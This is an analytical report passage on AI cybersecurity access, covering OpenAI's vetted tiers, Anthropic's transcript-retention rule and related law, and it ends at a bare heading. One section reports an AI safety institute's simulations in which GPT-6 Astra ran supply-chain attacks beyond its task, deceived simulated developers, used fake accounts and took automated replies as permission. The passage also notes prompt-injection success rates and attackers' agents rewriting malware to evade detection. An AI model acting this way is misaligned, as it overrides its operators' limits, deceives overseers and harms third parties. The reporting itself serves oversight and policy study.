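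These lines are harder to draw at the top tier. In one of OpenAI's August examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts its browser cookies, which can hold login sessions. Every other model in the comparison refused. A penetration tester and a thief could both use such a tool. OpenAI's abuse policy distinguishes them by intent and authorization, neither of which is visible in the code. Red therefore depends more than the other tiers on OpenAI having approved the right people.

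### Approval does not bring zero data retention

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model, in April, it tied vetting to record-keeping, warning that access to such models "may come with limitations, especially around no-visibility uses like Zero-Data Retention". The company was most concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request.

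That warning allowed exceptions, and so do the later rules. In June OpenAI told applicants that trusted access and ZDR were separate, and that approval for trusted access would not grant ZDR by default. The November help page repeats this. A customer can have both but needs separate approval for each. Even GPT-6 Cyber can run in a ZDR project if the customer has set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's monitoring system for customers whose transcripts it does not keep.

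A bank's security team could thus use OpenAI's most capable models without having its transcripts routinely stored, an arrangement Anthropic refused all customers in June for its own most capable models. But the team would have no right to this access, because OpenAI decides both applications and says that even a purchase does not guarantee Daybreak access.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI blocks individual requests from ZDR customers if they look suspicious, sometimes while the model is already answering. ZDR customers also face the same suspensions as ordinary API customers. OpenAI temporarily cuts off access only after suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer labels its end users with separate identifiers, OpenAI can suspend one person after warnings and human review. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organization.

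The extra check makes sense if OpenAI cannot review the text later, because it then has to act sooner and with less information. It probably also means that honest ZDR customers are interrupted more often. A security analyst who pastes in malware looks suspicious in that one request, even if her previous fifty requests would have made her purpose obvious.

### AISI's September test of Astra

Vetting users is meant to stop them from misusing a model. AISI's September results on a pre-release version of Astra concerned misalignment, which vetting users cannot prevent.

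AISI gave GPT-6 Astra security challenges in a simulation and watched whether it went after targets outside the assignment. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers that would normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra also invented people to deceive simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

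Instructions made a large difference in an earlier set of AISI runs that OpenAI included in Astra's system card. The model pursued attacks of this kind in 60 of 499 runs when the researchers did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet use. In the September tests, Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the work to listed local systems.

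Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply probably wasn't written by a human. A company that leaves an agent running overnight with automatic replies could have the same problem. OpenAI advises API customers to check each sensitive tool call against the approved scope and to block the action if no reviewer is available.

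A simulation like this can show that a model will choose an attack under some conditions and that clearer instructions make this less likely, but not how often the model would attack in ordinary use. AISI had removed a protection and chosen difficult challenges where earlier attempts had failed, which gave the model a reason to look for another way through. In OpenAI's own tests, the models ranked in the opposite order. In one of them, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The tasks and instructions differed, so both results may be correct, but neither measures how often the models misbehave in general.

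AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Other AI models generated the responses to Astra's commands, and Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in them. If it attacked because it believed nothing was real, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger. But models have also mistaken real systems for simulations. In a separate AISI test on the live internet, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. This makes it hard to dismiss the behavior as something models do only in simulations, though it doesn't confirm the figure for Astra.

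Because the test lacked the classifiers, it is more relevant to Daybreak Red, where OpenAI deliberately loosens its safeguards, than to the public. OpenAI acknowledged in August that reducing a model's safeguards adds risk from both misuse and misalignment. It has since trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within its task. In OpenAI's test, that model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. However, the company's staff worry that models may recognize such tests and behave differently.

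### What vetting establishes and whom it leaves out

OpenAI justifies vetting by arguing that the risk of a request depends on the user as well as on the model's ability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates by August. If OpenAI can identify defenders, it can loosen the filter for them and keep it tight for everyone else. Astra's public filter is fairly tight. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

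Permissive access can have substantial benefits. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. Most of the other published successes are OpenAI's own claims or endorsements from its customers, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in them. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

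An identity check establishes much less than the word "trusted" suggests. A passport photo links an account to a named person, which makes it riskier to commit a crime with that account and harder to return under another name after a ban. It doesn't show what the person intends or whether she is authorized to test a particular network. To judge those things, OpenAI relies on the applicant's description of the work and on legal promises. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

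Someone who steals a vetted user's login gets that user's access. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to sign in with a physical security key, which defeats most phishing attacks. The security key does not protect an API key that a programmer has left in a file, like the one that attackers used for three weeks in the ShinyHunters case. GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved networks, which helps more because the thief would also have to get inside the customer's network.

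An attacker can also take control of a vetted analyst's agent without access to the account. If the agent reads a web page or file that contains hidden instructions, it may follow them. The security firm Gray Swan estimated that, with 15 tries per scenario, such attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had its safeguards on in that test.

Insiders are even harder to catch, because an employee who decides to sell exploits has a real identity, a real employer and permission to use the model from the right network. Limiting Daybreak to a few employees reduces the number who could do this, but catching one of them depends on noticing what he asks for over time. OpenAI therefore still needs to monitor vetted users, and in one respect needs to monitor them more, because they can do more damage. This is the best argument for making permissive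 access conditional on transcript retention, even for a customer with an excellent reputation.

Vetting also shuts out honest people. Independent researchers cannot normally apply for Red, though many of them look for flaws for a living. Others may be unwilling to send a passport to a private company. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidize Daybreak for defenders with few resources, including water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers, but it gives priority to organizations in the United States, even though an underfunded hospital elsewhere needs the help as much and is no better able to pay for it.

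In April OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria and said it was not appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but its current rules leave reviewers considerable discretion. They weigh, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, a standard that a large security vendor will meet more easily than a newcomer. Some discretion is probably unavoidable for a model rated Critical, but OpenAI could publish how many applicants it rejects and why, so outsiders could see whether the process favors large customers.

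Some researchers object that even people who pass the review get too little access. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, TechCrunch reported complaints that Blue's limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. As with Fable's blocks, the complaint is stronger for attacks that models already in attackers' hands can carry out than for attacks that only Astra can. OpenAI's tiers partly follow this reasoning, since the rules are looser for older models than for Astra. Blue's limits will become harder to justify as open-weight models catch up.

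## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models

OpenAI lets customers apply for zero data retention (ZDR) even on its most capable models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it ruled out ZDR for both by requiring that transcripts be stored for 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from the company's own models. In the report, Anthropic predicted that the decision would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

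Anthropic probably believes its reasons for the rule, since it expects the rule to drive away customers. It is harder to judge whether those reasons justify storing a bank's source code, because most of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

### What Anthropic keeps and who can read it

The rule applies to every prompt and output of a covered model, on every platform where the model is available. Anthropic has since extended the list of covered models from two to six by adding the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos. It can also add future models, but its criteria include no measurable threshold, so customers cannot predict which model will be next.

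After 30 days the system automatically deletes the text, unless the law requires Anthropic to keep it or the text may be evidence of harm. On Anthropic's page about retention practices, the harm exception applies to text that automated systems have flagged. On its *Covered Models* page, the exception applies to text under a safety investigation, a term the page does not define. That page also describes 30 days as a minimum.

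Automated safety systems examine the stored text, but by default no Anthropic employee can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, and the tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic gives an automated flag as one example of what can lead to a review, so there may be others. Eligible organizations can also add customer-managed encryption keys.

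Anthropic refers customers to a white paper for more about its security program. Jetstream Security, which published an advisory on the rule, gives the paper's title as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*.

### Customers who already had zero data retention

A customer with zero data retention had to turn retention on before it could use Fable 5. Where the customer bought the model determined how it did this and who then held the transcripts.

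| Route to the model | What a ZDR customer had to do | Where the transcripts are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, directly from Anthropic | Turn on retention for chosen workspaces | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Turn on retention for chosen workspaces | With Anthropic, under the same controls |
| Amazon Bedrock | Enable retention in AWS | In Amazon's cloud |
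| Google Cloud Agent Platform | Enable retention in Google Cloud | In Google's cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Use a separate Azure subscription | Location not given in Anthropic's instructions |

Two of these routes go through Amazon. Bedrock keeps the bank's code with Amazon, which might be acceptable if the bank's contracts already allow that. If the bank instead buys the Claude Platform through AWS, Anthropic handles the data. Neither route keeps the transcripts in an account that the bank controls, an option Anthropic began to offer only in November.

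A workspace is a section of a customer's account with its own settings. The bank could create one for Fable 5, use it only for material that it is allowed to share, and keep ZDR in all its other workspaces. It would have to be careful about what else it ran in the Fable 5 workspace, because Anthropic made ZDR unavailable in any workspace that can access a covered model. Even a request to an older Opus model from that workspace would apparently lose ZDR.

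For companies using Claude Code through the Enterprise plan, the retention setting applies to the whole organization. Anthropic offered to help companies that did not want to change the setting create a separate sandbox organization. Either way, the customer had to make sure employees sent sensitive work to the right place, and a programmer who pasted confidential code into the Fable workspace could not withdraw it afterward.

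Anthropic has offered eligible customers a temporary zero data retention (ZDR) option since September. Jetstream Security had earlier described retention for these models as "mandatory and non-negotiable".

### Attacks that extend over many requests

Anthropic justifies the rule by arguing that some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed on its own. The simplest case is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of small variations on a forbidden request. The company is also concerned about espionage and data extortion, where an attacker may work for weeks without any single step revealing the purpose.

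Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A system administrator might ask either question, but when both are about the same company, they look more like preparation for a break-in.

In one example from Anthropic's September threat report, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude to find targets, register web domains, send phishing emails and run malware. The group's AI agents also checked whether security products had detected the malware, then rewrote it until those products no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Some of the requests must have looked dangerous individually, but registering a domain is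 routine for any small business.

Anthropic can better justify including customers with zero data retention (ZDR) by pointing to stolen credentials. It had approved these customers before exempting them, so few were likely to be attackers themselves. The risk comes mainly from people who use a customer's access without permission, dishonest employees, and end users of products the customer builds on Claude. If a criminal steals a bank's key, the bank's good record makes the criminal's requests look more trustworthy.

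According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reported in August that it had seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, data, employees or customers. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is the most relevant evidence in the Risk Report, and it shows that retention can protect the customer as well as the public. These cases show that the method sometimes works, but not how many attacks Anthropic would have caught by checking each request separately.

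### A worked example of counting flags

A simple way to look across requests is to count how often a classifier flags an account. As an invented example, suppose an attacker's campaign consists of 300 requests, nearly all of which look harmless, and the classifier flags 1% of them. Suppose also that it mistakenly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, and that each flag is independent of the others.

A campaign will produce three flags on average, and an ordinary account of the same size will produce 0.3. If Anthropic investigates any account with at least three flags, the chance that it investigates a given campaign is one minus the chances of zero, one and two flags:

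1 − 0.049 − 0.149 − 0.224 ≈ 0.58

The same calculation for an ordinary account gives about 0.4%. Other thresholds give different results.

| Flags needed for an investigation | Campaigns investigated | Ordinary accounts investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 26% |
| 2 | 80% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 58% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 35% | 0.03% |

If Anthropic investigated customers after one flag, it would find nearly all the campaigns but also investigate a quarter of its honest customers. If it waited for three flags, it would miss some campaigns but investigate almost no honest customers. A system that keeps no record of requests after answering them can't wait for three flags, because it can't count flags across requests.

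But this method needs only a count of flags, and Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results for ZDR customers, so it could have run this check in May without storing any of a bank's code. To justify the June rule, Anthropic has to show that storing the text itself adds something beyond those results.

### What the text adds

Counting flags works only if the classifier recognizes at least some of the attacker's requests. Real flags are not independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that the classifier misses will keep using it, and 300 requests may then produce no flags. If Anthropic later discovers the wording, it can run a better classifier over stored transcripts to identify who used it. It could not do this from the old flags alone, because the old classifier did not flag those requests.

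Anthropic has needed to review stored transcripts from its own contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, it ran all the traffic from its human feedback vendors, whose workers rate the models' answers, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of their flags, so there were no flags to count. Anthropic later ran a newer classifier on the stored transcripts. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts outside authorized testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

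This is good evidence that transcripts can replace missing flags, but weaker evidence for a 30-day rule. The gap lasted eleven months, so if Anthropic had deleted the contractors' transcripts after 30 days, it could have checked only about the last month.

Retention also helps only if someone reads the stored text. In July, Anthropic reviewed transcripts from its cybersecurity evaluations and within a day found the three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems. The two affected organizations it reached had not noticed anything, so without the transcripts the incidents might never have been discovered. However, thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic had not noticed them either until events at OpenAI prompted a large review. Anthropic had these transcripts all along, but it would have only 30 days to decide to review customers' text.

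Transcripts can also connect accounts run by the same attacker. Suppose the attacker in the worked example spreads the 300 requests evenly across ten accounts. Each account produces 0.3 flags on average, the same as an honest account with 300 requests, and the chance that any of the ten reaches three flags is only about 3%. Payment details or network addresses might connect the accounts, but a careful attacker will vary those. The content of the requests is harder to disguise, because the attacker is using all ten accounts to pursue the same target.

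In one such case from the threat report, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used different tools and ways of working, and at first seemed unrelated. Anthropic concluded from their methods and goals that they belonged to one operation. Investigators could hardly have made that connection with only a list of flags.

Finally, a person can read the text and decide whether an alarm is real. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 accounts in the worked example belong to attackers. With a threshold of three flags, Anthropic would investigate 58 of the attackers and about 357 honest customers, so only one alarm in seven would be correct. Without the text, Anthropic would have to either ignore the alarms or suspend hundreds of honest customers.

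Even with the transcripts, it can be difficult to tell an attacker from a legitimate researcher. One of the attackers in the threat report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. A reviewer who saw only his work on those flaw reports would have taken him for a legitimate researcher.

Detailed records also help Anthropic learn how attackers behave. For another study, Anthropic selected 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those where it knew enough to classify the attacker's methods. It found 482 sub-techniques, covering every stage of an attack. A developer can use such a list to improve its classifiers, which also protect ZDR customers.

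All of those bans came before the June rule, when Anthropic already kept most customers' transcripts and exempted only approved organizations. So the study supports transcript retention in general more than it supports ending the exemption. The rule adds a benefit only if it helps against attacks that pass through ZDR customers' accounts, and the public evidence of such attacks is mainly the stolen-credential cases in the Risk Report.

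### The September threat report

Anthropic published its threat report on September 10. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls it the company's most detailed account of how people misuse Claude. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and the only misuse it reported involving that class of model was one distillation case.

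Successful safeguards could explain this. In Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker succeeded about ten times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5, so a criminal short on time would probably choose the weaker model. Attackers may also have avoided Fable because they knew Anthropic was storing everything, in which case the rule deterred them and left no cases to report.

Low use could also explain it. Anthropic collected the report's cases over nine months and chose the most notable and novel. Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of that period, excluding the June suspension, and thezvi describes its adoption as relatively low. Even if attackers had been as interested in Fable as in Opus, there might have been few Fable cases notable enough to include.

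Or Anthropic may have missed some. Before the rule, it failed to notice one group using a Mythos-class model without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few workers at data-labeling vendors obtained a key to several models. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, without the classifiers that block biology requests.

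Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip and shut off the access within 90 minutes. It then reviewed the logs and considered the risk of serious harm low. Here too, the logs helped Anthropic investigate the incident but not discover it.

Missed cases are somewhat less likely for Fable 5 than for other models, because Anthropic stored transcripts of all the model's customer traffic until September. But readers cannot tell from the published report whether missed cases or one of the other explanations is correct. Anthropic could help by publishing how often people attempt serious misuse on Fable and on Opus, including the attempts it blocks. Many blocked attempts would suggest that the safeguards are the explanation, whereas few attempts of any kind would suggest low use. Anthropic could also plant simulated misuse campaigns in its own traffic and report how many its detection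 systems find.

On September 2, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported that Anthropic justified continued monitoring by citing "substantial evidence" of AI misuse. The company published that evidence a week later, but nearly all of it concerned models that the retention rule does not cover. This is awkward for the rule, because if misuse alone were the reason for retention, Anthropic would have a stronger case for ending zero data retention (ZDR) on Opus than on the models the rule covers.

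Anthropic's justification is that a successful attack with a stronger model could do much more damage, so it should set up detection before one happens. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means customers are giving up their privacy protection to prevent attacks that Anthropic has not yet publicly reported on these models, apart from the distillation case.

That exception fits the argument for reviewing many requests together. In its Risk Report, Anthropic counts distillation as successful only if the copier collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gains real ability from them. Anthropic could not detect an operation on that scale from any single request. Preventing distillation also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, so the company has a reason to want the transcripts apart from public safety.

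### Objections to the rule

Many customers worry about function creep, where a company collects data for one purpose and later uses it for another. Anthropic pledged in June that it would not train new Claude models on the transcripts or use them for any purpose unrelated to safety, and that it would log all human access. The pledge is fairly strict, but "safety" is a broad word, and the wording does not clearly rule out training a separate safety classifier on a customer's text.

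The rule could also spread to more models. Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs, who supports retention, told Global Security Mag in *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* that he expected it to become standard on newer models and probably reach older ones, where weaker safeguards make abuse more common. His prediction has been wrong so far, as Anthropic has added only models from the Fable and Mythos lines. Engadget reports that customers disliked the rule even after the company exempted its latest Opus model.

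The distinction between Mythos and Opus models may be hard to maintain, since Opus 5.5 without its safeguards came fairly close to Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's test on known vulnerabilities. As the Opus models improve, Anthropic will have to either extend the rule to them or explain why it treats models with similar abilities differently.

Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, would rather rely on law than on a supplier's promises. He compares the arrangement to bailment, the legal relationship in which one person looks after another's property. A garage, for example, may store a customer's car and repair it as agreed, but may not lend it out. On this view, an AI developer holding a customer's code would have a legal duty to use it only for the agreed purpose and then delete it. Anthropic could still retain data for safety, but would find it harder to widen the purpose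 later.

Storing the text also creates a risk of theft. When an agent works on a program, "all traffic" amounts to nearly the whole codebase, as the commenter pseudosavant pointed out in lebovic's Hacker News thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. A thief who got into Anthropic's stored data could therefore take recent work from many companies at once.

Anthropic answers that it has a documented and regularly tested security program and will notify customers of a breach as their contracts require. The 30-day limit also means a thief would normally find only the last month's text. Customer-managed keys may give eligible customers further protection.

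According to the Risk Report, Anthropic's protections for model weights, the files that contain the model itself, are meant to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop those. Transcripts may have different protections, but a defense contractor has little reason to assume that Anthropic protects customers' text better than its own most valuable asset.

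John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, thinks the dispute is exaggerated. He told Global Security Mag that companies once raised the same objections to storing data with Microsoft and Google, then got used to it, and that keeping logs is a basic part of security. Anyone with data too sensitive for a 30-day log can run an open-weight model on their own machines, as his company does.

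The comparison with cloud storage is only partly fair, because a bank that already accepts Amazon as a supplier has checked Amazon's security and written contracts accordingly, and would have to repeat that work for Anthropic. If the bank ran an open-weight model, it would lose the abilities that made it want Fable. Several large companies instead restricted their use of Anthropic's models, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic spent hundreds of hours with customers on an alternative.

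Anthropic's weakest answer is to the objection that it exempts flagged text from the 30-day limit. Anthropic said in June that it would delete transcripts after 30 days "in almost all cases", which Pseudosavant took to mean that the company could keep data for as long as it liked. Anthropic says the exceptions are rare, and it has a good reason to want them, since an attacker would benefit if evidence were deleted during an investigation. But neither of the two pages that define the rule sets a maximum period for keeping flagged text, so a customer that wants a limit would need to get one in its contract.

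Extended retention matters most to people whose legitimate work looks suspicious. Fable's classifiers are deliberately cautious in cybersecurity and biology. If the flags that extend retention are equally broad, Anthropic will keep the transcripts of security researchers and drug developers longer than anyone else's, even though these transcripts are among the most sensitive it holds. Anthropic could reduce the problem by extending retention only after a person has confirmed the flag, and by telling the customer about the extension unless that would alert a suspect.

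## Laws that require records and laws that limit them

Many of the customers who objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule cited their legal duties. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, on Jetstream Security's site, the lawyer Lutkus (2026) warned that the difference between 30-day storage and no storage is "critically important" for anyone bound by health privacy law, lawyer-client privilege or financial confidentiality.

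None of the main civilian laws flatly forbids an AI developer to store a customer's transcripts, though the rules for classified information are stricter. Some civilian laws limit who may hold a copy and on what terms. Others require a company to keep records, though seldom the complete transcript, and this duty usually falls on the customer rather than the developer.

### Duties to keep records

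The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loan applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. For a loan system, the record of an event might contain only a time, a version number and a score, which is closer to an audit log than to a transcript.

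Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, and who verified the result. The only content they must log is the input data that led to a match.

Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a company that provides a high-risk system to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organizations that use such a system. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or user controls, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that EU financial law requires of them.

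A bank that built a loan system on Fable would probably count as both the provider and the user of that system. The Act would require the bank to keep logs for six months, but Anthropic normally deletes its copy of the transcripts after 30 days. The bank would therefore need its own logs, which it could keep even under ZDR. Using Fable to fix the bank's ordinary code triggers none of these duties.

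The logging duties are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

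Some financial rules require firms to keep the full text of communications. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4(b)(4) requires brokers and securities dealers to keep the communications they send and receive about their business, including internal memos, for at least three years. If a broker uses Claude to draft an email to a client, the firm must keep the email. It is less clear whether the prompt and the discarded drafts also count as "communications", because the rule was written for messages between people. A cautious firm would store them anyway. The duty falls on the firm, so it is not a reason for Anthropic to keep a copy too.

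### Storage limits under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A complaint letter that a bank pastes into Claude contains a lot of it, while source code may contain little personal data beyond programmers' names.

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR allows an organization to keep personal data in identifiable form for no longer than its purpose requires. It sets no number of days, so a developer can store transcripts for 30 days if it can explain why it needs them that long. Anthropic's point that some attacks unfold over weeks is a reasonable explanation. Anthropic would find it harder to defend keeping flagged text with no stated maximum, because it would have to show in each case that the text was still needed.

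The GDPR also distinguishes between a processor, which handles data on a customer's instructions, and a controller, which decides why and how to use the data. Under Article 28, a processor must delete or return the data when its service ends, unless the law requires it to keep them. An AI developer that only answers a bank's prompts is a processor. If it stores those prompts to look for misuse, it is arguably pursuing its own purpose, and a regulator could treat it as a controller for that storage. It would then need its own legal basis for storing the prompts, and the bank might have to tell its customers that another company was using their data. These requirements may explain some of the paperwork that regulated firms complained about in June.

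### Lawyers, doctors and professional secrecy

Section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime for doctors, lawyers, tax consultants and several other professionals to disclose secrets they learn through their work. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or two years if the person did it for money or to harm someone. Prosecutors can act only at the request of the victim or, if the victim has died, a relative or heir.

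The section does allow professionals to use outside suppliers. In the English translation hosted by the legal publisher juris, subsection 3 lets a professional reveal secrets to people involved in the work, as far as this is necessary to use their services. Under subsection 4, if the supplier leaks a secret, the professional is also liable unless she took care to bind the supplier formally to secrecy.

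Whether this permits Anthropic's 30-day rule depends on what "necessary" means. A Munich law firm that wants Fable to analyze a client's contract has to show Fable the contract, but it isn't obvious that the firm has to let Anthropic keep it for a month afterwards. The firm could argue that the storage is necessary because Anthropic won't provide Fable without it. But the storage serves Anthropic's monitoring rather than the client's case, and the firm could do much of the same work on an Opus model with ZDR.

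*Claude Mythos*, the German company Gosign's guide to which models such firms can use, concludes that mandatory retention and data sharing rule the model out for client, patient and personnel data "regardless of any contractual arrangement". Gosign sells advice on this choice, and its reading of the statute is not settled law. For Fable, Anthropic's temporary ZDR option would remove the 30-day copy, but the law firm would still have to bind Anthropic to secrecy.

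Lawyer-client privilege in the United States lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer, even in court, but it has no rule about how long anyone may store a copy. If the lawyer shares a communication with an outsider, a court may decide that it is no longer confidential and that the privilege is lost. Courts generally make an exception for people who help the lawyer do her job, such as interpreters. An AI developer that has promised confidentiality resembles these helpers in some respects, but less so if its staff can open the text for the developer's own safety purposes.

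Lawyers also have professional duties that apply whether or not a document is privileged. Rule 1.6(c) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized disclosure of client information. Lutkus adds that Rule 1.1, on competence, requires lawyers to understand the risks of the technology they use. On that view, a lawyer who wrongly assumes that her firm's ZDR agreement covers Fable may have breached that duty even if nobody reads the stored text.

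### Anthropic's terms for health data

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, allows a hospital to store patient data with a supplier if they first sign a business associate agreement (BAA) under 45 CFR 164.504(e). The agreement restricts what the supplier may do with the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. When the contract ends, the supplier must return or destroy the data if feasible.

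Anthropic used to be stricter than the law. In 2024 it offered a business associate agreement (BAA) only for its API, and only to customers who qualified for zero retention. By 2026 its "HIPAA-ready" services used standard retention. The table lists the main arrangements in Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*.

| Service and setting | Covered by the BAA | Can use covered models such as Fable 5 |
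|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready API, standard retention | Yes | Yes |
| Regular API, ZDR | Yes | No |
| Regular API, standard retention | No | Yes |
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan, standard retention | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, ZDR | Yes | No |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, standard retention and HIPAA settings | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, standard retention without HIPAA settings | No | Yes |

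Anthropic can authorize an exception for a particular customer where the table rules out covered models under zero data retention (ZDR). Without an exception, a hospital that chose ZDR in 2024 to get a business associate agreement (BAA) now has to give up ZDR to use Fable on patient data.

The riskiest arrangements are the ones in which Fable works but the BAA does not apply. A hospital programmer could open Claude Code, select Fable and paste in patient records without seeing an error message, even though the hospital had no agreement covering that use. Anthropic leaves it to the customer to prevent this. One API organization cannot be both HIPAA-ready and under ZDR, so a hospital that wants Fable for patient data and ZDR for its programmers needs two organizations.

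The HIPAA settings also make Claude Code less useful by turning off cloud sessions, web page retrieval and the vulnerability scanner Claude Security. Connectors to services such as Gmail and Google Drive can still work, but the BAA does not cover them.

Hospitals that buy Claude through a cloud company should get the terms in writing. In October 2026 Anthropic excluded services bought through third-party clouds from its business associate agreement, but in November it listed Claude in Microsoft Foundry as covered. Anthropic may have changed its policy, though the November guidance still excludes Claude Code when it runs through Foundry.

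### A hospital summarizes a patient's file

Suppose a doctor at a US hospital is discharging a patient after heart surgery. She needs to send the patient's family doctor a one-page summary of a 200-page file. The hospital has a BAA with Anthropic, and the hospital's own software sends the file to Fable 5.2 through the HIPAA-ready API. Fable returns a draft. The doctor corrects a wrong dose and signs the summary.

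The hospital must keep the signed summary, which is now part of the patient's medical record. Federal rules require hospitals that take Medicare patients to keep medical records for at least five years (42 CFR 482.24), and state laws may require longer. HIPAA sets no retention period for medical records, but it requires the hospital to keep its compliance documents, including the BAA, for six years. It also requires a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data (45 CFR 164.312). An audit log that shows which doctor ran the summary, for which patient and when, would help meet that requirement.

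None of these rules clearly requires the hospital to keep the transcript. The prompt repeats a file the hospital already has, and the draft with the wrong dose is not the document the doctor signed. The hospital may still want the transcript, because if the wrong dose had reached the family doctor and harmed the patient, the draft would show whether the mistake came from Fable or from the doctor's edits.

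Anthropic may hold all 200 pages and the draft for at least 30 days and check them for misuse. HIPAA allows a supplier to use patient data to serve the hospital and, if the BAA permits, for the supplier's own management and legal responsibilities. The regulation does not specify whether these uses include looking for misuse across many customers. Anthropic has a good case when it is trying to catch a thief using the hospital's stolen key, since that protects the hospital's own patients. Its case is weaker if it uses the file to study how attackers behave in general.

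If the hospital does not want Anthropic to keep a copy, it can run the summary on an Opus model in a separate ZDR organization, which the BAA also covers. It can also ask for the temporary ZDR option for Fable. HIPAA therefore does not prevent this hospital from using Fable, though a research contract or the hospital's own policy might.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI preservation order

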